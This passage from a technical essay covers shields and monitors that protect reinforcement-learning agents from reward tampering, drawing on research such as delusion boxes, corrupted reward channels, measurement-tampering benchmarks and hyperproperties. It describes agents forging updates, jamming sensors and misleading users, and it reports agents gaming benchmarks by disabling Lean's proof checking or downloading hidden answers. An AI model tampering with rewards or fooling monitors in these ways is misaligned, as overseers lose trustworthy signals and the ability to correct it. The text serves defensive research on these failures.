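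If the reward function is learned from feedback, the model should include that feedback too. Otherwise, an agent that corrupts the training data can corrupt the reward function through an update that is technically authorised. Everitt and colleagues call this feedback tampering.

The modeller also has to decide which people are part of the reward machinery. Everitt and colleagues cite the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to get more "likes". If that is true, and the intended task is to serve useful content, they would count it as tampering by systems already in use. But a recommender system has to affect its users to do its job. If the specification forbids every influence on them, the shield has to block every recommendation, and if it leaves users' moods out of the reward machinery, the shield allows manipulation as part of the task. The modeller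 has to draw a line between these extremes, and the formula enforces that line even if it is badly placed.

### Telling an update from an attack

Legitimate updates are easy to recognise in the grid because they happen on one cell. In another of Everitt and colleagues' hypothetical examples, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out that it can write its own update, replacing its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward. The forged and real updates arrive by the same channel, so a formula that permits changes "during an update" permits both. The label has to depend on something that the agent cannot produce, such as the manufacturer's digital signature, and the shield must then also keep the signing key out of the agent's reach.

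The grid also assumes that the designers want the same thing throughout, so a single visit is enough. If they revise the intended reward during a run, the user formula no longer helps, because the agent has already satisfied it. Let "revised" be true when the designers have a new version ready, and "push" when an object enters the goal area. The requirement becomes

G(revised → (¬push W user))

After each revision, the agent must not push anything else into the goal area until it has returned to the user. This is also a safety property, but it protects less because objects already in the goal area keep earning reward at the old rates until the agent returns. Until then, the observed and intended rewards can differ, and the agent may have a reason to delay returning.

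A harder case is a genuine update that the agent brought about by misleading the person who made it. This cannot happen in the grid, because a visit to the user sets the intended values no matter what the agent did beforehand. But real users form their opinions partly from what the agent shows them, so a user who has seen only the agent's successes may sincerely approve a reward function they would otherwise have rejected. That run still satisfies G(change → user), along with any other formula that checks only who made the change and through which channel.

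The modeller can forbid particular means of persuasion, such as deleting error logs before a review, and these bans are safety properties like the others. A general ban on improper influence is different, because whether the agent has broken it depends on what the user would have decided if the agent had behaved otherwise.

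## When the agent can alter what the shield sees

A shield guarantees that the labels it receives satisfy the formula. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the labels are accurate because the simulator supplies the agent's true position. Outside a simulator, each label comes from a sensor. If the agent can alter the sensor, the labels can satisfy the formula even when the agent's actual behavior violates it.

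Suppose the level gauge in the hot-water tank jams at 50 litres. The abstraction allows the level to stay constant whether the valve is open or shut, so it does not rule out a constant reading. The shield lets the agent leave the valve open, the tank overflows, and the recorded trace still satisfies G(level < 100). Alshiekh and colleagues' correctness theorem still holds because it covers only the labels that the observer function f produces, and the jammed gauge is now part of f.

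A cruder alteration might make the gauge reading drop from 50 litres to 10 in one second, which the abstraction rules out. From then on the shield allows every action, because its guarantee applies only while the abstraction holds. A designer can instead treat an impossible reading as an alarm and switch to a fallback such as braking or landing, which *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests for systems that have left the winning region. This alarm would detect the drop to 10 litres but not the gauge jammed at 50.

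The same overview recommends modelling sensors as failing with some small probability, since assuming that they never fail is too optimistic and assuming that they always fail is too pessimistic. This works for wear and tear, but less well for a fault that earns the agent more reward, because a learning agent will cause that fault as often as it can.

### Input tampering and the delusion box

A reward function relies on some relationship between its observations and the features of the world that matter for the task. Everitt and colleagues allow this relationship to vary normally, as when a robot turns its head and its view changes. The agent tampers with the input if it pushes the relationship outside the range that the designers intended. The definition refers to task-relevant features because a camera with a picture of a diamond in front of it still shows what is in front of it, but the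 image is no longer evidence about diamonds in the goal area.

In the fake-diamond grid, the camera covers four cells. Each visit to a special tile sticks a fake diamond over one of them, and the fakes stay on the lens as the agent moves. The agent gets the most reward by filling its whole view with fakes and then going to the goal area. In the model, the observation is O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ), where Θᴼ describes the state of the camera, so input tampering is a change to Θᴼ. A shield can forbid visits to the special tile, as it does for the parameter tiles, provided it can locate the agent without the camera.

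The agent's motive to cover the camera depends partly on what else uses it. If the agent navigates by the same images that determine its reward, it loses information when it covers the lens. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can cover that one and still see where it is going. Separate cameras are better for the shield, though, because a shield with its own camera can still register the real scene after the agent has covered the reward function's camera. Some reward designs remove the motive altogether, but a shield has to work even when the motive remains.

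In the extreme case, the agent has complete control over its inputs. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) defines a delusion box as any mechanism that lets an agent modify its own inputs. At each step, the agent's action has two parts, an ordinary action and a program d for the box. The world produces an observation oᵉ, and the agent receives d(oᵉ). The box initially passes every observation through unchanged.

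A reinforcement-learning agent can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 forever. Ring and Orseau estimate when it will do so. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to there being such a box, and r̄ the reward per step it expects if there is one and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay full reward. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

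P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If honest work pays 0.5 per step, the agent needs to be only two-thirds sure that the box exists.

Ring and Orseau argue that agents built to reach a goal or to predict their inputs would use the box too. Of the four kinds they consider, only a knowledge-seeking agent would not use it consistently, because the box hides the environment the agent wants to learn about. The goal-seeking and predicting agents have to replace their observations and so lose accurate information about the environment, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent needs to overwrite only its reward and can still observe everything else accurately.

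If the shield also sees the world through the box, the agent controls the shield's labels, and the shield can rely only on what its model predicts from the agent's actions. But the program d is part of an action, so a shield that filters whole actions could reject every program except the one that changes nothing. It would need no sensor to do this, and it would act while its labels were still accurate. A real robot, however, has no separate action for reprogramming its inputs, so the designer has to know which ordinary movements have that effect.

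### Corrupted reward data

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied how much an agent can learn when only some of its reward data may be false. Their corrupt-reward Markov decision process has a true reward function Ṙ and a corruption function C. In state s, the agent receives

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. C maps every true reward to 1 when the robot is in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged in states where the sensor works.

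They measure performance by regret, the true reward that a policy loses compared with the best policy for the actual environment. If the agent cannot rule out any true reward function or any corruption function, then every policy π satisfies

worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × the largest worst-case regret of any policy

No policy can have a worst-case regret less than half that of the worst policy. Any environment has a mirror image in which the true reward in each state is 1 − Ṙ(s) and the corruption function keeps the observed rewards the same. The agent receives the same data in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. Its regrets in the two add up to the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies, so at least one of them is half the gap or more.

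The argument also applies to a shield's labels. If any state might produce any label, the labels cannot distinguish safe states from unsafe ones, so the designer has to assume some limit on the corruption.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues assume that some states are known to be free of corruption and that at most q of the others are corrupt. Ordinary reinforcement learning can still fail under these assumptions, because the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so no other state can provide evidence that a corrupt state's high reward is false. In their test grid, one tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, while the best uncorrupted tiles had a reward of 0.9. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, averaged 0.924 in observed reward and 0.0092 in true reward. Everitt and colleagues also prove that an agent that treats observed reward merely as evidence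 about true reward can do almost as badly as possible.

Letting the agent learn a state's reward from other states solves the problem. Suppose there are two states, rewards are 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, but they could also be 0 and 0 (if the second state is corrupt) or 1 and 1 (if the first is). Suppose instead that the agent can learn both rewards from either state, and is told "0 and 1" in both. The true rewards must then be 0 and 1, because otherwise both states would have to be corrupt.

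In general, the agent can learn the true rewards if, for every state, it can get reports either from a state known to be uncorrupted or from more than 2q states, enough for a majority vote to always be correct. For example, the house robot could ask a person in the kitchen about the value of standing in the shower.

This remedy assumes that most states remain uncorrupted. The fake diamonds on the lens violate that assumption because the agent sees them in every cell it visits. Returning to the laboratory helps only if someone there cleans the lens.

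### Sensors that check sensors

A designer might add a label "intact", which is true when a sensor works as intended, and require G(intact). Some device has to report this label. If the sensor reports on itself, an altered sensor can report that it is intact. If a second sensor reports on the first, the agent may alter the second beforehand, so the designer needs a third to check the second, and so on. Two sensors that check each other don't help if the agent can alter both in one step. The regress ends only at a device that the agent cannot affect, and no label can confirm that such a device exists, so its existence has to be an assumption of the model.

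Another option is to have the model predict "intact" rather than have a device measure it. If the model records which actions can alter a sensor, the shield can block those actions in advance, and no device has to check the sensor afterwards. The protection then depends on the model listing every such action.

Adding more sensors helps only if the agent can't reach all of them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes templates for short Python programs in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a vault that starts with a diamond in it. Three measurements check for the diamond: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a printout of the contents. In one program, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and overwrites the functions behind the shine reading and the printout. The robber then removes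 the diamond, and all three measurements still indicate that it is there. All three go through the same vault object, which both characters can rewrite, so they can be faked together even though their accidental failures might well be independent. The programs show that such a combined fake is possible, but not how often an AI system would produce one.

If the designer can limit how many sensors the agent corrupts, control theory gives the number of sensors required. Its equivalent of a shield is a supervisor, a program that enables or disables events based on what it observes. *Supervisory Control of Discrete-event Systems under Attacks* (Wakaiki, Tabuada and Hespanha, 2017) proves that a supervisor can enforce exactly the desired behaviour if and only if no event outside its control can break the requirement and no two histories that call for different decisions can look the same after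 tampering.

In their example, an attacker has to carry out several exploits in sequence to steal a user's credentials. A separate log records each exploit, and the attacker may control one of the logs, adding or deleting entries. The supervisor must admit legitimate users and refuse the attacker. This is possible with three or more logs but not with one or two. With two logs, if the only entry is "exploit 1", the supervisor can't tell whether the attacker faked that entry and the user is legitimate, or the attacker carried out both exploits and deleted the entry from the second log. With three logs, a completed attack leaves entries in at least two of them, while tampering with one log can create false entries only in that log. This matches the majority-vote condition of more than 2q sources, with q = 1.

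A supervisor needs fewer logs if it is allowed to refuse legitimate users. With two logs, at least one of which is accurate, it can safely refuse access whenever either has an entry. By the same reasoning, q + 1 sensors are enough for safety when at most q are false, as long as each accurate one would register the violation. However, a single false sensor can then block harmless actions indefinitely.

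A supervisor that can only enable or disable events may also be unable to compensate for corrupted readings. *Attack-Resilient Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) gives an example in which the supervisor would have to change the readings back, which it cannot do.

### Tracking every state that is still possible

A shield can also work with unreliable labels by tracking every state the system might be in. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes shields that maintain a belief support, which is the set of all states consistent with the actions and observations so far. After each action, the shield replaces every state in the set with all its possible successors, then deletes those that could not have produced the new observation. It allows an action only if the agent can still satisfy the specification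 from every set that might result.

The method requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. If the specification only lists states to avoid, the model may include transitions that never happen. But Carr and colleagues' theorems take the observation function as given, so the model must represent an altered sensor explicitly, as a set of extra states with their own readings. *Modeling and Control of Discrete Event Systems under Joint Sensor-Actuator Cyber Attacks* (2022) does something similar for supervisors, computing state estimates from observations that an attacker may have altered.

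A four-cell example shows what such a shield would do. The cells are in a row, and the robot works in cell 3. Entering cell 4 changes the robot's reward function, so the requirement is never to enter it. A sensor reads "near" in cell 3 and "safe" in cells 1 and 2. Entering cell 1 may alter the sensor, which then reads "safe" everywhere. Any move may fail and leave the robot where it was. The robot starts in cell 2 with the sensor intact. An asterisk marks states with an altered sensor, so 3\* means "in cell 3 with an altered sensor".

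| Move and reading | States still possible | Moves the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| start | 2 | left, right |
| left, "safe" | 1, 2, 1\* | left, right |
| right, "safe" | 1, 2, 1\*, 2\* | left, right |
| right, "safe" | 1, 2, 1\*, 2\*, 3\* | left |
| left, "safe" | 1, 2, 1\*, 2\*, 3\* | left |

If the sensor had read "near" after either move to the right, the state could only have been 3, because an altered sensor never reads "near".

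A shield whose model left out the altered sensor would have only cells 1 and 2 on its list throughout, and would always allow a move to the right. If the sensor was altered and every move succeeded, the robot would be in cell 3 after the second move right. A third move right would put it on the reward tile, with the sensor still reading "safe".

The cautious shield prevents this, but it also stops the robot from working. Because any move may fail, 3\* stays on the list however often the robot moves left, so the shield never allows a move to the right again. This happens even if the sensor was never altered, because the robot can no longer reach cell 3, where a reading of "near" would prove the sensor intact.

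Blocking the first move left would be better. The robot would then always be in cell 2 or 3, the readings would show which, and it could work indefinitely. The shield can derive this restriction if the specification requires the robot to do its work. Carr and colleagues use reach-avoid specifications, which require the agent to avoid bad states and to reach a goal with probability 1. Once the robot has moved left, it can't be certain of reaching cell 3 without risking cell 4, so a reach-avoid shield would block the move without any rule about sensors. It could do so only because the model includes the possibility that entering cell 1 alters the sensor.

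Carr and colleagues tested their shields with five learning algorithms in six grid environments. In one, a rover gets noisy readings of its position and battery level. In another, an agent crosses a maze of traps and observes only whether it is standing on a trap or at the exit. The models had between 37 and 5,976 states, and each shield took between 2 and 167 seconds to compute. The table gives the number of violations for one of the algorithms, REINFORCE, over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six environments.

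| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Giving the agent the list of possible states without the shield helped it learn but did not make it safe. The agents could not alter their sensors in any of these environments, so the zeros show that the method works with limited sensors, but not whether it works with sensors under attack.

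Even without tampering, the method can be too cautious to use. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) tested Carr and colleagues' shield on four tasks in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. It worked well for balancing a pole, where each observation nearly identifies the state. In the task of steering a taxiing aircraft by camera, the neural network misread the aircraft's position so often that there was no winning region, and the shield blocked almost every run from the start. In a version of the trap maze with 50 states and three possible observations, 98–99% of runs got stuck. In a version of the rover task, there were too many possible lists to compute a shield.

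Part of the trouble is that the list treats a state with a probability of 0.49 the same as one with a probability of 0.0001. In the four-cell example, 3\* remains on the list even after ten moves to the left. Scarbro and Mangal's own shield tracks probabilities. It uses labelled data to estimate a range for the probability of each misreading, and allows an action only if the action is safe with probability at least β for every estimate within those ranges. At the setting with the fewest failures, 25.5% of taxiing runs failed and 21.5% got stuck.

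The guarantee also weakens as the run gets longer. Over H steps, the proven lower bound on the probability of staying safe is (βγ)^H, where γ is the minimum probability that an action counted as safe keeps the system in its safe region for one more step. For the 20-step taxiing task, with β = 0.95 and γ = 1, the bound is about 36%.

Scarbro and Mangal assume that the probability of a misreading depends only on the true state and not on the agent's policy. This assumption is reasonable for a network that sometimes misjudges a runway, but an agent that covers its camera changes the probabilities. The designer can add "camera covered" to the states and estimate how often each action leads there. But if the model's "move left" stands for many slightly different real movements, the agent may learn to make the one that covers the camera, and an estimate made before training will be far too low.

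## Stating that reward may depend only on the task

A formula such as G(¬tile) protects reward by forbidding one way of tampering with it. Formulas about changed parameters or altered sensors forbid others, but none of them covers a method that its author overlooked. The requirement behind them is that reward should depend only on the task, which can be stated without listing any methods of tampering.

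A single run can't show what its reward depends on. If an agent finishes with a diamond and a rock in the goal area and receives 2 points, the points could have come from the objects or from a flipped tile. But if another run puts the same objects in the same cells and earns 0, the reward must depend on something other than the objects. Computer-security researchers have faced this problem since the early 1980s, because whether a program leaks a secret depends on what it would have output if the secret had been different.

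### Requirements on sets of runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a trace property as a set of traces. A system satisfies it if every trace the system can produce belongs to the set. All the formulas for the tank and the grid define trace properties. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the set of all traces the system can produce is one of those sets. Whether one trace is acceptable can therefore depend on which other traces the system can produce.

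For example, "the mean response time in each run is under one second" is a trace property. "The mean response time over all runs is under one second" is a hyperproperty, because a slow run is acceptable if enough of the others are fast.

Any trace property P can be restated as the hyperproperty consisting of all subsets of P. Clarkson and Schneider call this hyperproperty the lift of P and write it [P]. A hyperproperty is equivalent to a trace property only if it is the lift of one.

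Hyperproperties also generalise safety. A violation of an ordinary safety property shows in a finite beginning of one trace, while a violation of a k-safety hyperproperty shows in finite beginnings of at most k traces, and nothing the system does later can repair it. For example, if a system splits a secret into k shares and outputs one share per run, k runs together can reveal the secret even though no single run does.

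The best-known hyperproperty is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. It requires that commands from users with high security clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. Observational determinism, one of many later variants, requires any two runs that look the same to a low-clearance user at the start to keep looking the same. Two finite traces are enough to show a violation, so observational determinism is a 2-safety hyperproperty.

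This variant suits shields because they work by removing runs, which can break some other information-flow requirements. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Removing every run except those that output the secret bit leaves a system that always leaks it. Clarkson and Schneider prove that a system that satisfies a safety hyperproperty still satisfies it after losing some of its runs.

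### The requirement as a formula over two runs

Ordinary temporal logic describes one trace at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL, which adds the quantifiers ∀π ("for every trace π") and ∃π ("for some trace π"). A subscript shows which trace a statement is about, so a_π means that a is true on trace π.

Let "task" stand for everything that the designers want reward to depend on. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, that is the positions of the diamond and the rocks. The requirement is then

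∀π. ∀π′. G(task_π = task_π′ → reward_π = reward_π′)

The formula requires any two runs to have the same reward at every step where they have the same task state. Clarkson and Schneider don't discuss reward, so this formula and the proofs about it are applications of their definitions, not published theorems.

The following two runs violate the formula. In both, the agent visits the user, so the parameters start out correct, and then delivers the diamond and one rock.

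| Moves | Honest run | Tampering run | Honest reward | Tampering reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | visit the user, push the diamond into the goal area | the same | 0, then 1 | 0, then 1 |
| 9–11 | walk back to B4 | the same | 1 | 1 |
| 12–13 | step down to B5 and back | step left onto the rock tile and back | 1 | 1 |
| 14–17 | walk round to E5 | the same | 1 | 1 |
| 18–19 | push the rock up from E4 to E2 | the same | 1, then 0 | 1, then 2 |

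Both agents then walk into the edge of the grid forever. At every step, the objects are in the same cells in both runs. The flipped parameter has no effect on reward until move 19, when the rock arrives. The honest run then earns 1 − 1 = 0 per step, and the tampering run earns 1 + 1 = 2.

**The requirement is not a trace property.** Let h be the honest run, t the tampering run, and I the collection of all sets of traces that satisfy the formula.

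1. The set {h} is in I. The only run available for comparison with h is h itself, and its reward at any step equals itself. For the same reason, {t} is in I.
2. Suppose that I were the lift of some trace property P. Since {h} and {t} are both in I, h and t would both belong to P.
3. The set {h, t} would then be a subset of P, and so it would be in I.
4. But h and t have the same task state and different rewards at move 19, so {h, t} is not in I. The supposition is therefore false.

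Every formula of ordinary temporal logic defines a trace property, so none is equivalent to the two-run formula. The two-run formula is a 2-safety hyperproperty, because any violation can be detected from finite prefixes of two traces.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies the same argument to what language-model assistants disclose. In its example, a scheduling assistant may reveal which calendar slots are free but not why the others are busy. The assistant offers slot 10 in a run where a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 in a run where that same busy slot is a confidential interview. Either offer is acceptable alone, but together they show that the choice depended on why the other slot was busy.

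### Choosing what to compare

The formula's meaning depends on what the designer counts as the task. If "task" included the reward parameters, the task state would determine the reward, and every agent in the grid would satisfy the formula however much it tampered. Pandey and colleagues prove the corresponding result for disclosures, that every system satisfies the requirement unless there are two traces that agree on everything the disclosure may depend on but differ in what they disclose. If "task" included nothing, all runs would have to earn the same reward at each step, and the agent could learn nothing from the reward.

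The designer must also choose which runs the formula covers. A trained agent with a fixed policy in a deterministic grid produces only one run, and that run by itself satisfies the formula even if the agent tampers. The formula therefore has to cover every run that the environment and the shield permit.

Finkbeiner (2023) points out in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* that HyperLTL compares traces only at the same time step. Suppose that after move 19 of the honest run, the agent walks to the rock tile and flips it. Its reward jumps from 0 to 2 although no object has moved. Taken alone, this run still satisfies the formula, because the two rewards occur at different steps. A designer can catch this case by also requiring the reward to be the same whenever a task state recurs within a run. This is an ordinary safety property that can be checked on a single run. But it misses the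 tampering run in the table, where the agent flips the tile before any rock is in the goal area and so never earns two different rewards for the same positions.

A Markov decision process may assign rewards partly by chance, so two runs without tampering can have the same task state and different rewards. The designer can restrict the comparison to runs with the same random draws, which works if the model represents those draws as inputs that the agent cannot affect. Alternatively, the designer can require the same task state to give the same reward probabilities, but this is no longer a comparison of two traces. Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, treat a broad class of hyperproperties that can be expressed by comparing individual runs. The only hyperproperties they know of outside this class that are worth verifying involve probabilities. Finkbeiner lists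 several logics designed for such requirements.

### When an ordinary safety property is enough

The proof shows that no trace property is equivalent to the two-run formula. But a stricter trace property could still imply the formula, and a shield could enforce that property instead.

Suppose the designers have a trusted function, ref, that computes the correct reward from the task state. They can then require

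G(reward = ref(task))

This is a safety property of single traces. If every run satisfies it, any two runs with the same task state have the same reward, so the two-run formula also holds. We can tell that the tampering run violates the single-trace property without comparing it to another run, because at move 19 the correct reward is 0 and the observed reward is 2.

A set of runs satisfies the two-run formula exactly when some function of the task state and the step number gives the reward in all of them. If such a function exists, runs in the same task state at the same step have the same reward. Conversely, if the two-run formula holds, every run that reaches a given task state at a given step has the same reward there, and those rewards define the function. The reference formula also specifies which function it must be. The honest run fits "diamonds minus rocks" and the tampering run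 fits "diamonds plus rocks", but no single function fits both runs.

The shield built from the tile and user formulas therefore gives the grid integrity in the two-run sense, because it keeps the observed reward equal to the intended reward at every step of every run.

A shield built from the reference formula would allow more behavior. The grid's parameters start out swapped, so an agent that avoids the user and steps once on each tile sets both to their intended values. All its later rewards are correct, and the reference formula permits this behavior. Everitt and colleagues would still count it as tampering, because the agent broke the conditions under which the designers trusted the reward function.

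Designers who can compute ref should often simply use it as the agent's reward. But some references are available only during testing, such as the hidden score in DeepMind's version of the grid. Many real tasks have no reference at all, which is why their designers use an imperfect reward function.

A designer without a reference can forbid interference. Let "write" be true when the agent's action changes any part of the reward machinery:

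G(¬write)

This safety property implies the two-run formula under three assumptions:

- The machinery starts in the same state in every run.
- Nothing except the agent's actions can change it.
- The reward depends only on the task state and the state of the machinery.

Under these assumptions, the machinery stays in its starting state m₀ throughout every run. The reward then depends only on the task state, so equal task states give equal rewards.

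Each assumption can fail. The parameters may start with different values in different runs. A disk fault may corrupt them, which would violate the two-run formula even though the agent did nothing wrong. If the reward function relies on a camera, the reward also depends on what is stuck to the lens, so the designer has to count the camera as machinery and sticking a fake diamond on it as a write.

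The rule is also stricter than necessary. If an agent steps onto the rock tile, off it and on again before moving any rock, all its later rewards stay the same, but the rule forbids both visits.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to protecting the scores of language-model agents in benchmarks. It checks six structural rules, including that the agent must not control anything belonging to the scoring procedure and that the score must come from a trusted source. A violation of any of these rules can be seen in a single run. It also uses a finite model to check that at least one honest route to a reward remains, since a system that blocked everything would never break a rule.

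One of their examples contains both a harmless write and a harmful one. An agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. It tried to edit a stored build cache and gave up, and the edit did not affect the accepted result. It also submitted a source file that switched off part of Lean's proof checking, and received full marks for an invalid proof. The scoring program ran in isolation and the agent was allowed to submit the file, so a rule that protected only the scoring program's own files would not have covered this. Zheng and colleagues' rules do cover it, because the file also contained settings for the checker. The two-run formula would cover it too if "task" meant "has submitted a valid proof", because another run that submitted an invalid proof with checking switched on would have the same task state but earn nothing.

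The two-run formula itself also becomes an ordinary safety property if the model contains two copies of the system. Clarkson and Schneider prove that any k-safety hyperproperty of a system is equivalent to a safety property of k copies running side by side. For reward, the property of the doubled system is

G(task₁ = task₂ → reward₁ = reward₂)

where the subscripts refer to the two copies. An ordinary verification tool can check this before anyone deploys the agent. One copy of the grid, including its parameters, has up to 510,048 states, so two copies have up to about 260 billion. Checking the reference formula on one copy is much less work. A running agent, moreover, produces only one of the two runs, so the doubled model does not immediately provide something that a shield can observe.

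### Consistent but wrong rewards

A reward function that always gives the maximum reward satisfies the two-run formula, because any two runs earn the same reward whatever their task states. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent with such a function also has no incentive to tamper with it. The reward channel has perfect integrity, but the agent cannot learn anything from the reward.

In a less extreme example from the grid, a shield that keeps the parameters from ever changing leaves them swapped. The rewards then depend only on the positions of the objects, so the formula holds, even though the agent is rewarded for rocks instead of diamonds in every run.

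Tampering can also satisfy the formula if it happens the same way in every run. Suppose a badly designed shield forced every agent to visit the user and then flip the rock tile before moving any object. All runs would earn "diamonds plus rocks", so comparing them would not reveal the tampering. A shield that allowed only one possible run would also satisfy the formula. Of the three formulas, only the one with the trusted reference guarantees that the reward is correct.

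The formula also permits cheating that doesn't alter the scoring. In another of Zheng and colleagues' examples, agents had to identify which records in a data set referred to the same customer. One agent built a program to do this, while another downloaded the hidden answers and submitted them, and both received full marks. If "task" means the submitted answer, the formula allows equal answers to receive equal marks. Designers who want reward to depend on how the agent found the answer must include that in the task state, which requires a way to observe it.

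### Making room for updates

As written, the two-run formula also forbids legitimate corrections. For example, in one run the agent might visit the user and then push a rock into the goal area, while in another it avoids the user and pushes the same rock to the same cell. Once the rock is in place, the agent earns −1 per step in the first run and +1 in the second. This violates the formula because the task states match and the rewards differ, even though they differ only because the user corrected the reward function in the first run.

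Information-security researchers have a similar problem with passwords. A login program must reveal whether a password is correct, but strict noninterference forbids that. Clarkson and colleagues allow this release, called declassification, by adding the permitted information to the formula's condition. Two runs then have to look the same to an outsider only if the password check also gives the same result in both.

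The same method works for reward. Let "version" be the most recent reward function that the user has authorised:

∀π. ∀π′. G((task_π = task_π′ ∧ version_π = version_π′) → reward_π = reward_π′)

The formula now allows the agent that visited the user and the one that did not to receive different rewards, because their authorised versions differ. The honest and tampering runs in the table still violate it, because both agents visited the user and so have the same authorised version, but their rewards at move 19 are 0 and 2.

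With this exception, an agent can avoid being corrected without violating the formula. The designer therefore still needs the user formula as well, and also has to keep the agent from forging the version.

In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem of this form about the memory of language-model agents. Their system prevents text from web pages and tools from influencing an agent unless the user, or a program acting for the user, confirms it at a gate. The theorem compares two runs with identical user input and random draws, in which the untrusted text may differ in any way. If the gate displays the same things and records the same decisions in both runs, the agent behaves identically. The untrusted text can therefore influence the agent only through what the gate displays. Jiang and colleagues checked the core of the proof by computer. Their system protects an agent from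 its surroundings, whereas reward needs protection from the agent. In both cases, the exception for approved values establishes who approved a value but doesn't ensure that the approval was wise.

An agent may still obtain a genuine update by misleading the user. A designer could try to rule this out with another two-run formula, requiring the same authorised version whenever the user's original wishes are the same. But this formula would also forbid the agent from changing the user's mind with accurate information, such as a report that the current reward function is failing.

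A more selective requirement needs more than two runs. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) describes a condition that limits an attacker's influence over which secrets a program releases. It compares four runs, combining two attacker behaviours with two secrets, to check whether the attacker's behaviour changes what the program reveals about the secret. For reward, the four runs could pair each of two agent behaviours before a review with each of two users, one strict and one lenient. If the agent shows its full error log, the strict user rejects a proposed reward function and the lenient user approves it. If the agent deletes the log first, both approve. Any one of these approvals could be legitimate, but the four runs together show that deleting the log prevented the strict user's standards from affecting the decision.

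## Enforcing an information-flow requirement on a running agent

Checking the two-run formula requires comparing runs, but a program that monitors a running agent observes only one run at a time. Computer security researchers have long studied what such a program can enforce.

### What a monitor can enforce from one run

An execution monitor is a program that watches another program's steps and halts it before it breaks a rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that execution monitors can enforce only safety properties. Schneider's monitors have access only to the steps so far, not to what the program will do next or would have done in other circumstances. A monitor therefore has to judge each run separately, which limits it to trace properties. It also has to act in time, so every violation must be detectable from a finite initial part of the run. Shields that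 overwrite bad actions instead of halting the program have the same limit.

A shield's model lets it act before a violation becomes unavoidable, but the shield still checks one run at a time. It can therefore guarantee the two-run formula only by enforcing a stricter trace property, such as the combined tile and user formulas in the rocks-and-diamonds grid.

Basin (2012) refined Schneider's result by separating the actions a monitor can stop from those it can only observe, such as a user correcting the agent without being asked.

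In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) determines which policies a gate can enforce by checking a language-model agent's tool calls, such as emails and payments, before they take effect. A gate enforces a policy if it is sound, meaning that no violation gets through whatever the agent proposes, and transparent, meaning that it never alters a compliant run. Ray proves that a gate can enforce a policy exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate can compute whether a finite run has already violated it. Computing this can require memory. For example, a gate that caps daily transfers to each recipient needs a counter for each recipient and day.

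To prove that the policy must be a safety property, suppose it is not. Then there is a forbidden run whose every finite beginning could still continue as a compliant run. If the agent proposes the actions of this run one by one, the gate has to allow each of them, because blocking one would alter a compliant run that starts the same way. The gate therefore lets the whole forbidden run through. Gates that choose at random or substitute actions have the same limit.

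Earlier theory included more powerful monitors, called edit automata, which can hold an action and release it later. Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton holds the payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate must allow or block the payment immediately. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the gate cannot reverse the payment. If it blocks the payment, it alters a run that might have complied.

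An agent's actions are often irreversible, but a training program can store the rewards from a batch of runs, compare the runs, and discard suspect rewards before updating the policy. This does not undo whatever the agent did to the reward machinery, but it keeps the agent from learning from those rewards.

### Why one run cannot reveal the violation

Pandey and colleagues prove a sharper result about requirements that compare runs. A monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of such a requirement. They study disclosure, as in the scheduling assistant whose choice of slot must not depend on why other slots are busy. Any single run satisfies that requirement because there is no other run to compare it with, so a monitor that never flags a compliant run cannot flag any run. The proof assumes nothing about how the monitor decides or how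 much of the run it observes, so using a more capable model as the monitor does not help.

The result extends to agents that behave randomly, as language models usually do. For these agents, the requirement is that the probability of each disclosure does not depend on the unauthorised information. Suppose the assistant offers slot 11. It may have flipped a coin between slots 10 and 11, or it may offer slot 11 only when the busy slot is a confidential interview. If the monitor cannot observe why the slot is busy, it has the same evidence in both cases, so any decision it makes will be wrong in one of them.

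Comparing many runs helps but never gives certainty, because a leaky agent's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to a safe agent's. Suppose the assistant offers slot 11 in 50% of runs when the meeting is ordinary and in 60% when it is confidential. A standard test at the 5% significance level needs nearly 400 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the figures are 50% and 51%, the test needs about 39,000 runs of each kind.

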